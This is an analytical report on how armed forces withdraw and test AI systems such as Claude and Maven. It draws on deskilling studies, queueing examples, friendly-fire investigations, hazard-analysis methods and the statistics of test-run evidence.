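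If nobody lists a dependency, people discover it when something stops working. Suppose a logistics program uses Claude to translate messages from an allied port. Nobody thinks of the program as an AI system, so it isn't in the inventory, and when Claude is switched off the messages arrive untranslated. Staff can see that failure, but if the program skips any message it can't read, they may keep believing that the port has sent nothing.

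The way the Department had deployed Claude probably limited the damage. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Removing it could slow a headquarters but could not leave an aircraft without a controller. A model that directed drones or assigned interceptors to incoming missiles would be far harder to withdraw.

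### A replacement with different faults

Every model makes its own kinds of mistake, and users learn by experience which answers need checking. When the model changes, that knowledge goes out of date. Kahn worries about a somewhat higher risk of automation bias in the early stages, because people will still be checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

Suppose Claude gets five summaries in a hundred wrong and its users catch four of them, so one bad summary gets through. Its replacement also gets five in a hundred wrong, but in places where users aren't used to looking, so they catch only two. Three bad summaries now get through, although the new model makes no more errors than the old one. To be as safe on its first day as Claude was, the replacement would have to get no more than about 1.7% of summaries wrong, a third of Claude's rate.

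The gap should narrow as people learn, so it is mostly a problem in the first weeks or months, but it recurs with every change of model. Michael's plan to keep several models available and switch to whichever is leading would keep the Department from depending on one supplier, but its staff would have to learn a new model's faults more often.

### Do people lose the skill?

When an AI tool is switched off, a person often has to do the work unaided, and may be out of practice. The only direct evidence on this comes from civilian medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The software marks possible growths on the video as the doctor watches, much as Maven draws boxes on drone footage.

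After the centres introduced the AI, they did some examinations with it and some without. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with unassisted examinations from the three months after, to see whether the doctors had become worse at working alone. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 28 years.

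Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found growths in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145.

That is a worrying drop for three months, but the study was not an experiment, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Nobody can rule this out, because the study did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths.

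The mix of patients also changed. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which by itself should have raised the detection rate, because men are more likely to have adenomas. After adjusting for this and other differences, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detection. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, which suggests that the doctors were mainly missing less serious growths.

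The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for other direct evidence on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI and found none. Evidence published since then is less alarming. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent because a prospective trial found that doctors neither gained nor lost skill. The trial was probably *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which used a Norwegian quality register to track how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

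If the Polish result is real, attention may explain it better than forgetting. Zhou cites an experiment in which people using such software moved their eyes less across the screen. Someone used to waiting for the software to draw a box may keep waiting after it is switched off. An image analyst could plausibly do the same, although nobody seems to have tested this.

A soldier who has used Maven since training may never have built a target file by hand, and so may have no old skill to recover when the system is switched off. The Polish centres did not have this problem, because their doctors had learned their trade decades before the software existed.

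### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted about four weeks in April 2023, provides civilian evidence about a sudden cut-off. The economics paper *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used the ban to measure what programmers lost. It compared records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for users in Italy and users in Austria, France and Spain, who kept their access. The records covered 27 March to 9 April.

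The comparison removes influences that all four countries shared. If output fell by 2% in the other countries, perhaps because Easter was approaching, and by 10% in Italy, the estimated effect of the ban would be the difference, a fall of 8 percentage points. This method works only if Italian programmers' output would have followed the same trend as the others' without the ban.

The measured losses were modest. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users recovered quickly from the disruption and that there was no systematic effect on their total activity on the site. Users who listed no organisation on their profile showed no systematic effect at all.

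These results are a poor guide to what a headquarters would lose. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, so few people had reorganised their work around it or forgotten how to manage without it. Programmers could also get around the ban with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. *Beyond Code* acknowledges that this could make the ban look less harmful than it was. Counts of GitHub activity are also a weak measure of code quality.

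The workarounds may be the more useful finding for armed forces. Staff on a classified network can't reach a banned model through a foreign server, but they can delay, as some did in March, or use their own subscriptions at home. A ban without an adequate replacement may push work onto devices that security staff can't monitor.

### How to wind a programme down

The Department's experience and the civilian studies suggest a sequence for withdrawing a system that people depend on, but this sequence is not an established military procedure.

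| Step | What staff do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every use, including those inside suppliers' products, with an owner for each | A brief trial cut-off reveals nothing new |
| Fallback | Choose another tool or a manual method for each use | Ordinary users have met a minimum standard with it, at a realistic workload |
| Parallel running | Give both systems the same work and compare the answers | Users can predict where the new system goes wrong |
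| Staged withdrawal | Remove the old system from one group of users at a time | The last group's errors and delays have returned to normal |
| A way back | Keep the old version, its prompts and its workflows for a fixed period | The period ends without a serious failure |
| Practice | Work without any AI at regular intervals | Never; this continues with the new system |

A trial cut-off is the quickest way to improve an inventory of the programs that depend on a model. If administrators switch the model off for an hour on a quiet day, with staff warned and ready to restore it, any forgotten program that depends on it may fail while the consequences are small. They would need to look for missing results as well as error messages, and an hour-long test won't reveal a program that runs once a month.

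Finding a fallback has become harder as Maven has grown. A Pentagon AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Fewer systems are cheaper to run and easier to learn. But once administrators have shut down the old systems and their users have moved to other jobs, the military can no longer fall back on them, even if its contingency plan says it can. Keeping one running for a small group would cost money every year and might look wasteful as long as Maven worked.

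Running the old and new models in parallel deals with the problem of unfamiliar errors. Suppose both models answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 images, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 95 times. Analysts who check only those cases will see nearly all the mistakes, including about 48 by the new model, which should be enough to learn what kinds of mistakes it tends to make. They will miss the two or three cases in which both models are wrong. That number rises sharply if the models share a source of error, such as an outdated record of a school, because both will then make the same mistake.

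The order of withdrawal depends on the reason for it. Davies told officials to start with nuclear weapons and missile defence, which makes sense if the fear is sabotage, because a hostile supplier could do the most damage there. If the main risk is a clumsy replacement, the order should be reversed, so that staff make their early mistakes on office work rather than missile defence. A force that fears both could disconnect the old model from its critical systems early and bring in the replacement there last, but it would need enough trained people to do the work by hand in between.

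Keeping the option to return to the old system is useful but has drawbacks. In March, officials and contractors were already asking whether to move quickly to another supplier or to remove Anthropic's products in a way that would let them return if the Department changed its mind. They had good reason to ask, since one court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and another for the government on 25 September, four days before the deadline. But the option to return encourages people to wait, as the agency that counted on a settlement did. It is also a risk if the old system really is unsafe. Setting a fixed date for the option to expire would limit both problems.

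The Department's test for exemptions may have discouraged preparation too. A unit could keep Claude only if it had no viable alternative, so a unit that had already found one did not qualify. The Department also required a plan for reducing the risk, which helped a little, but a deadline for having an alternative would have helped more.

Regular practice without AI reduces output less than it seems. A cell that produces only a fifth as much by hand loses 4% of its output if it works that way one day in twenty. It keeps the skill and learns each month how long the manual method takes. Some managers are doing the opposite. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work to the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The rule was meant to make people learn the new tools, which is reasonable, but it means that nobody there finishes anything without them.

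### When to stop at once

Sometimes a gradual withdrawal is the wrong choice because the system does too much harm while it is being phased out. The decision depends on whether that harm is greater than the extra harm a sudden stop would cause.

Suppose stopping a system suddenly would do 60 units of extra harm. If the system does one unit of harm a day, it could do up to 180 units during a 180-day wind-down, so people should stop it now. If it does a tenth of a unit a day, it would do at most 18 units during the wind-down, which is then the better choice. Now suppose the force has a tested fallback that cuts the harm of a sudden stop from 60 units to 10. Stopping at once is then better even for the less harmful system. Preparing for a wind-down therefore also reduces the harm of an emergency shutdown.

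Immediate shutdown is clearly right when there is good evidence that an enemy can control a system or read what its users type. It is also right when a system keeps proposing protected sites as targets and nobody can say why. In such cases a worse replacement, or none at all, is acceptable, because a headquarters that proposes no targets for a day does less harm than one that proposes hospitals. The answer is less clear for a system that protects people from attack, because a ship's faulty missile defence may still be better than nothing until another ship arrives.

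People can often stop the dangerous part of a programme and keep the rest running. If the fault is in one database, administrators can block proposals that depend on it while analysts keep using the map and the live video. Whether the shutdown is full or partial, somebody has to withdraw any bad target files already in the queue.

The Department's timetable shows how it weighed these risks for Claude. Davies wrote of potentially catastrophic danger, yet she allowed 180 days for the wind-down and then restarted that period, while the military kept using the model in a war. If officials had thought sabotage likely in the near term, they would surely have disconnected Claude from nuclear systems within days. The delay fits better with the Department's other argument, that it could not keep depending on new versions from a supplier with its own conditions. That kind of risk grows over months,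 so a wind-down is a sensible response.

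## Why is it hard to predict effects when only part of an organisation uses the system?

The order to remove Claude covered the whole Department, but most changes to military AI reach only some offices. A headquarters may give a new tool to its analysts but not its lawyers, or one brigade may get it a year before the next. The tool still affects the people who lack it, because it changes the work they receive. Economists call it a spillover when a unit that uses a system affects one that does not. Anyone who studies only the users will miss this effect, both when the tool arrives and when it is switched off.

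### A queue for the lawyers

In the headquarters example, analysts propose targets with AI and lawyers review every proposal without it. Suppose the lawyers work as one team that can review ten cases an hour, so a review takes six minutes on average. Ten analysts working by hand send them eight cases an hour. The lawyers have enough time overall, but cases arrive irregularly, and when several come at once some have to wait. For a simple queue like this one, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is:

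1 ÷ (cases the team can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

With eight arrivals an hour, the average time per case is 1 ÷ (10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes, of which the review takes only six. If the analysts become slightly faster and send 9.5 cases an hour, the average rises to 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5) hours, or two hours. A 19% increase in cases quadruples the average time because the lawyers have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

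AI produces a much bigger jump. If each analyst can do five times as much with it, the lawyers receive 40 cases an hour. They can review only 10, so the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows by 30 cases an hour. To keep pace, they would have to cut each review from 6 minutes to 1.5, or the headquarters would need four times as many lawyers. A rate of 40 an hour is plausible. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Maven helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about 42 an hour. The number of people who reviewed them is not public.

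Now suppose that after ten hours, with 300 cases waiting, the commander moves eight of the ten analysts to other jobs, because two analysts with AI can produce the original eight cases an hour. If somebody then switches the AI off, the two remaining analysts can propose only 1.6 cases an hour by hand.

The commander may notice no change for a while, because the lawyers still have the 300 old cases. If they work around the clock, they can keep delivering ten reviewed cases an hour for about 36 hours. The last of the old cases waits 30 hours for its review, so its imagery may be more than a day out of date. Then the flow drops to 1.6 cases an hour. By then, the other eight analysts are busy elsewhere.

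| Situation | New cases per hour | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ten analysts by hand | 8 | 30 minutes |
| Ten slightly faster analysts | 9.5 | 2 hours |
| Ten analysts with AI | 40 | No limit: 30 more cases wait each hour |
| Two analysts with AI, no backlog | 8 | 30 minutes |
| Two analysts after the AI goes off, no backlog | 1.6 | About 7 minutes |

The last row is the most misleading. Seven minutes is the legal cell's best review time ever, so a commander who tracked only review times would think the shutdown had gone well, even though the headquarters had lost 80% of its output.

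These results assume that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. They also assume that the lawyers take cases one at a time in order of arrival. In real headquarters, people drop cases, move urgent ones to the front and hurry under pressure, and the calculation leaves all of this out. If every review took exactly six minutes, the 30 minutes would fall to 18 and the two hours to about one. The two-hour figure is also a long-run average that would take days to build up, so a trial lasting one afternoon would understate the delay. The backlog at 40 cases an hour hardly depends on these assumptions, since it comes from subtracting the 10 cases reviewed each hour from the 40 that arrive.

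### Why a pilot can mislead

Before giving a tool to everyone, an organisation usually gives it to a few people and compares them with their colleagues. This comparison works when the tool affects only its user, as better reading glasses do, but it can fail badly when users and non-users share a queue, a radio network or a stock of ammunition.

Write an analyst's result as Y(a, p). Here *a* is 1 if the analyst uses AI and 0 if not, and *p* is the share of all the analysts in the headquarters who use it. Three differences matter:

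- Y(1, p) − Y(0, p) is the direct effect, the gap between users and non-users when a share *p* of analysts have AI.
- Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0) is the spillover on analysts who don't have it.
- Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) is the effect of giving AI to everyone.

A pilot inside one headquarters measures the direct effect, but the commander usually wants to know the effect of giving AI to everyone. The legal review queue shows how much these effects can differ. The table shows how many cases each analyst gets through review in an hour, assuming the lawyers still handle ten in total and take them in the order they arrive.

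| Analysts using AI | New cases per hour | Reviewed per user | Reviewed per non-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8 | – | 0.80 |
| 1 of 10 | 11.2 | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| 5 of 10 | 24 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 of 10 | 40 | 1.00 | – |

Giving every analyst AI raises the number of cases each gets through review from 0.80 to 1.00 an hour. This 25% gain comes entirely from using up the lawyers' spare time. With five users, however, the pilot results suggest that AI makes an analyst five times as productive, because users get 1.67 cases an hour through review and non-users get 0.33. The pilot overstates the gain because the non-users' cases are stuck behind the users' cases, which cuts the non-users' results by more than half. Their results therefore don't show how analysts would perform in a headquarters without AI.

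Spillovers can also help units without the system, in which case a pilot understates the benefit. If a unit with AI spots an incoming drone and warns neighbouring units that lack AI, they do better too, and the gap in performance between the two groups shrinks.

Most published claims about military AI count only its effects on the people who use it. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael said that AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He gave the figure as an illustration rather than a measurement, and even if it is right, it leaves out the officials who have to check the draft and the congressional staff who have to read it. Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. The law fixes the number of reports, so faster drafting won't increase it, but it could easily make each report longer. The comparison from exercises in which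 about 20 soldiers matched a 2,000-person targeting cell also leaves out the people who act on the cell's output.

### Varying the share of users

A saturation design measures the direct effect and the spillover separately. Suppose an army has 40 similar headquarters. Researchers randomly split them into four groups of ten and give the AI to none of the analysts in each headquarters in the first group, 10% in the second, 50% in the third and all in the fourth. In the 10% and 50% groups, a lottery within each headquarters decides which analysts receive it.

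In headquarters where half the analysts have AI, the direct effect is the gap between users and non-users. To find the spillover, researchers compare those non-users with analysts in headquarters that have no AI. Neither group has the tool, so any difference beyond chance comes from its use by the first group's colleagues. The full effect of adoption is the difference between headquarters where everyone has AI and those where nobody does.

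*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) used this design to study a French programme that helped young, educated people find work. The researchers randomly set the share of job seekers who would be offered help in each of 235 local labour markets, at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and then chose the individuals by lottery. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely than others to have a stable job, but part of that gain came at the expense of job seekers outside it, and the gain later faded. A pilot in a single town would have made the programme look considerably better than it was.

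Armed forces would find the design harder to use. It needs many groups that don't affect one another, so headquarters that share a database or a pool of aircraft can't count as separate groups. There are plenty of battalions, but only about a dozen top-level US commands. Commanders at war won't accept a lottery to decide who gets a tool they believe in, and they shouldn't have to. It is more practical to use delays that occur anyway. If a tool can't reach every brigade at once, the army can draw lots for the order and record results in the brigades still waiting. The same approach works when an army withdraws a system in stages.

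There appears to be no published saturation trial of a military AI system, so the sizes of these spillovers are unknown.

### Units whose equipment does not match

The best-documented harm from mismatched military systems is friendly fire. The two cases here are useful because investigators published a lot about how the units involved came to see different things, although neither case was an AI accident.

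On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. No AI was involved. Both services were enforcing the same no-fly zone, and an Air Force radar plane was overhead to coordinate them. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Army officer Scott Snook traced a long series of mismatches. The fighters had newer, jam-resistant radios that the helicopters lacked, and the helicopters were on a different frequency, so the crews could not hear one another. The fighters checked electronically for friendly aircraft, but the helicopters were set to answer with a code meant for use outside the zone. A separate electronic check also failed to get a steady reply. The fighter pilots flew past to identify the helicopters by sight and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried external fuel tanks, for Iraqi helicopters.

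The new radios protected the fighters against Iraqi jamming but made it harder for them to talk to any aircraft that had not received the radios. This was a spillover from partial adoption. The helicopter crews' habit of using one code everywhere had caused no trouble for years. Snook calls this "practical drift", in which local habits slowly move away from the written procedure and nobody notices until two units have to work closely together.

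The cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser was defending the carrier *Harry S. Truman* against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, and its crew mistook a returning jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's two crew members ejected before the missile struck. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The published findings do not mention AI, although the ship's Aegis combat system is highly automated. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives a detailed account of the Navy's investigation.

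*Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group of ships, yet it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones was failing on and off, and the sailors on watch did not know it. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

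Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, but the officer who could have ordered a halt did not do so for almost five minutes. Even a prompt order would probably have come too late to save the first jet.

Despite the mismatched systems, investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy removed him from command. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members challenging a mistake. But the Navy also found that the fault in the identification equipment affected other kinds of ship. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting weaknesses in Aegis.

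AI could create similar mismatches without any equipment breaking. One headquarters' software might check new imagery and mark a building as cleared, while a neighbouring headquarters uses an older model that still marks it as hostile. Both systems may be working as designed, and the danger appears only when one headquarters asks the other for a strike.

### How unevenly do armed forces use AI?

Maven's 100,000 users are a small minority of the roughly three million people who work for the Department. The Department also uses AI for widely different tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists predicting when equipment will need maintenance, analysing intelligence, supporting planning and matching people's skills to jobs. Each use affects a different group of people who don't use the system themselves. For example, software that predicts engine faults changes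 the orders that arrive at a parts depot, even if the depot uses no AI.

Access differs even among users of the same platform. A photograph published by Vincent shows a Department task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents on GenAI.mil in July 2026, but the official who complained about the platform that September could not build agents. Kane and Chaudhry argue that without more staff, infrastructure and clear policies, adoption will stay confined to "a handful of early-adopter offices". They point out that the Department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects.

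Kane and Chaudhry also describe an imbalance much like the one in the queue. In May 2026 the Department raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but they say it did not make matching increases in its workforce, legal staff or capacity to evaluate the products. The Department's January strategy also requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. Offices that meet this deadline will change models often, while slower offices keep older ones, so the differences between units may grow even as total adoption rises.

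Predicting the effects of a change requires knowing who uses what, and the Department's records have been incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department's inventory of AI left out classified activities. Those presumably include most of the software used for targeting. The Department later satisfied the auditors' recommendation by producing a roadmap, which is only a plan for a complete inventory. Another recommendation, to define who is responsible for what in AI work, is still open. In August 2026, officials expected to finish that guidance by April 2027, about five years after the recommendation.

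Nobody has a complete and usable picture of the military's technology projects. In February 2026 GAO reported on all of these projects, not just AI. An official in the Department's research office estimated that its data covered only 70 to 80% of the projects under way in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Officials in that office said the services do not seem to have a full view of their own projects. Air Force officials disagreed, and said the research office receives more data than it has the staff to analyse.

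Gaps of this size matter more for chains of systems than for single ones. If an inventory lists 75% of all systems and each omission is independent, the chance that it contains all five systems in a particular chain is 0.75^5, or about 24%. The true figure could be higher because omissions are probably clustered, as one secretive office may leave out everything it has. An analyst using such an inventory to trace the effects of a shutdown would still fairly often be unable to follow the whole chain.

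Outside scrutiny is also incomplete. GAO left the Department out of its review of AI inventories at 23 civilian agencies because it had recently reported on the Department separately. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Department and three other agencies did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI. An office that discovers a harmful spillover therefore has no reliable way to warn the next office that buys the same product.

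### Maps and hazard analysis

A dependency map is the simplest tool for predicting spillovers. Staff draw a box for each team, program and data source, and an arrow wherever one needs something from another. They then follow the arrows to predict the effect of a change. A map would show that the lawyers depend on the analysts.

A plain map would not show that the lawyers are about to be overwhelmed, because the arrow looks the same whether it carries eight cases an hour or 40. Writing the normal and maximum rates beside each arrow easily fixes this. Missing links are harder to spot. If the leaked account of the Minab school strike is right, the tool that held the analyst's correction was not connected to the official targeting database. A map of existing connections would have had no arrow there, so only someone who asked which connections should exist would have noticed the gap.

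System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to raise that kind of question. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because accidents often happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Next, they diagram who controls whom and what feedback each controller gets. They then use four standard prompts to ask how each control action could be unsafe, and look for what might cause it to be. The table applies the prompts to the lawyers' approval of a target.

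| Prompt | Example in the headquarters |
|---|---|
| The action is missing when needed | An urgent, lawful target waits in the backlog while a launcher prepares to fire |
| The action causes harm when given | A lawyer approves a file based on an outdated record |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Approval arrives 30 hours after the imagery was taken |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | An approval stays valid after families move into the building |

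Analysts looking for causes of the late approval would trace it to the queue, and from there to the AI that another team uses. They could easily miss this connection if they used fault trees, an older method that works backwards from an accident through combinations of failures, because nothing in the queue has failed.

There is some evidence that STPA works on military systems. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson says that STPA found so many ways the US missile defence system could launch an interceptor by accident that officials delayed deployment for six months. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, reports that in comparisons STPA found all the problems that older methods found and many more. Leveson and Thomas both promote STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. STPA also does not estimate how likely each problem is, so a longer list of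 problems is not necessarily better.

STPA's greatest weakness is that analysts can examine only the organisation they have drawn. In 1994 the official diagram would have shown fighters and helicopters under common control with working codes. To find the danger, analysts would have had to ask the helicopter crews which code they used. Interviews with junior staff are therefore at least as important as the diagram. Missing entries in an AI inventory also weaken STPA as much as they weaken a map.

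### Exercises

Exercises can expose problems that nobody thought to include in a diagram, because people bring their real habits, equipment and misunderstandings. Participants can also see backlogs build up, for example among the lawyers. An exercise can test a partial shutdown by taking the AI away from one team and watching how this affects the others over the next two days.

Joint exercises only work if they last long enough for units to learn something. An official from the *Truman*'s group told investigators that its joint training had lasted two days and that the staff "never really got a chance to learn from the integration". They had a list to get through, so they could not stop when something failed and try another way. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quotes the investigation's finding that the shortage of training "adversely impacted interoperability" between the cruiser and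 the carrier's aircraft.

No programme of exercises can cover every mixture of users and non-users. If each of ten offices either has AI or doesn't, there are 1,024 possible mixtures, and more if the offices can have different models. Planners have to choose a few to test, and the most useful are probably the current mixture, the one they expect next year, and the one that would follow a sudden shutdown.

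### Are some accidents impossible to foresee?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however thoroughly people analyse them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators cannot follow, and the systems are tightly coupled, which means that each step triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow developed the argument after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve there had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, because the light responded to the command sent to the valve and not to the valve's position. Operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water.

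Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, applied this argument to neural networks in weapons. They added that an enemy would deliberately look for such weaknesses, so accidents that are rare in peacetime could become common in war. They expected that people could analyse most machine-speed engagements only afterwards, and wanted weapons to record which inputs led to which actions. After a first accident, such records could prevent a repeat.

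Some evidence from military history supports Perrow. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of American nuclear forces for near-accidents and described them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. The sabotage alarm was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered pilots to take off, and fighters with nuclear weapons began to move. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing and stopped them. Nobody planning security in Duluth would have predicted that an intruder there could trigger an order to launch aircraft in Wisconsin.

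A critic could answer that, although nobody could have foreseen the exact sequence of events at Volk Field, a simple test of the alarm would have found the bad wiring that made it dangerous. In the Black Hawk case, a single joint check of radios and codes would have revealed most of the mismatches. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and after any accident somebody can claim that the system had too much of both. Leveson and several colleagues consider him too pessimistic because they think he gave too much weight to backup equipment, which does add complexity, and too little to designs that remove dangerous interactions.

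Other researchers studied organisations that run hazardous systems with few accidents, including aircraft carriers, and attributed their safety to constant training and a culture in which junior people speak up. The *Gettysburg* investigation fits this account well, because both were missing. It also shows that a force can lose them quickly when a ship spends most of its time away from the rest of the force.

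Perrow seems to be right that planners will not predict every chain of events, but they can still find many of the weak links, as his critics argue. Coupling is the part of his theory that a headquarters can do most about. The half-hour wait for the lawyers is a nuisance, but it loosens the coupling by giving an analyst time to withdraw a mistaken file before anyone acts on it. Giving the lawyers AI would remove the backlog and most of that time. A wrong record could then pass from the database to the commander in a couple of minutes, so the headquarters would need to add a deliberate pause elsewhere, preferably just before the strike.

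## Can control and shutdown be tested well enough?

A deliberate pause, an off switch or a failsafe protects people only if it works in combat, so armed forces need to find out beforehand whether it will. Testers can learn a good deal about a stop mechanism at modest cost, but it is much harder to show how rarely a complicated AI system will fail in war.

### Developmental and operational testing

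In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification, usually one function at a time, and fix the faults they find. In operational testing, typical military users try to do their jobs with the system under realistic conditions. A stop button can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. When an engineer presses it on a test bench, the motor halts in half a second, but a tired gunner in the field at night may take 12 seconds to find it, or may not realise that anything is wrong.

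In 1983 Congress created an independent office to oversee operational testing, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). One reason was that the M16 rifle had jammed in Vietnam after the Army changed the propellant in its ammunition. According to CBS News, the law bars any weapon system from entering full production without DOT&E's sign-off.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains DOT&E's main rules on AI. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see and that allows for false or corrupted inputs. They must evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. They must also support safeguards such as "automated alert or disengage systems" and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, because test procedures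 for them are not yet mature. It therefore doesn't cover the language models that analysts use in Maven.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has chapters on adversarial testing and on deliberately following a system's failure paths, but it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI more generally, so it gives some guidance for developmental testing of a language model that helps propose targets. The manual for operational testing does not cover such a model.

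### More control, more testing

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, its standard for system safety, ties the rigour of software testing to how much control the software has and how bad an accident could be. Analysts start with a hazard, such as a drone releasing a bomb over its own troops, and put the software into one of five categories:

- Autonomous: the software controls hardware, and nobody can step in safely in time.
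- Semi-autonomous: it controls hardware, but a person or an independent safeguard has time to step in.
- Redundant fault tolerant: it issues commands, but independent safeguards also have to fail before anyone is hurt.
- Influential: it gives people information that they use to decide.
- No safety impact.

Slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, reproduce the matrix that combines the category and severity into a criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding.

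| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Other NDIA slides explain that at index 1, the team analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and tests safety in depth. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none. If the team doesn't complete the work, the standard assigns the hazard a risk level based on the index, according to a third set of NDIA slides. An official then has to accept that risk.

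The category depends on whether a person actually has time to intervene. The software that proposes targets in the headquarters example is classed as influential, so even a catastrophic hazard gets an index of 3. If the commander approves targets too quickly to check them, the software has far more control than that category implies. Semi-autonomous software would get an index of 1 for the same hazard. A programme office can therefore reduce its testing burden by assuming an attentive operator, so somebody should test that assumption before relying on it.

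Neural networks are also harder to check than ordinary software. Engineers can read ordinary code to work out what a program will do, but a network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in this way. Evaluators therefore have to rely less on code analysis and more on testing.

### What a run of clean tests can show

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the 95% upper limit on the failure rate by asking which value of *p* would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

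(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. A good system can also fall short by bad luck. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

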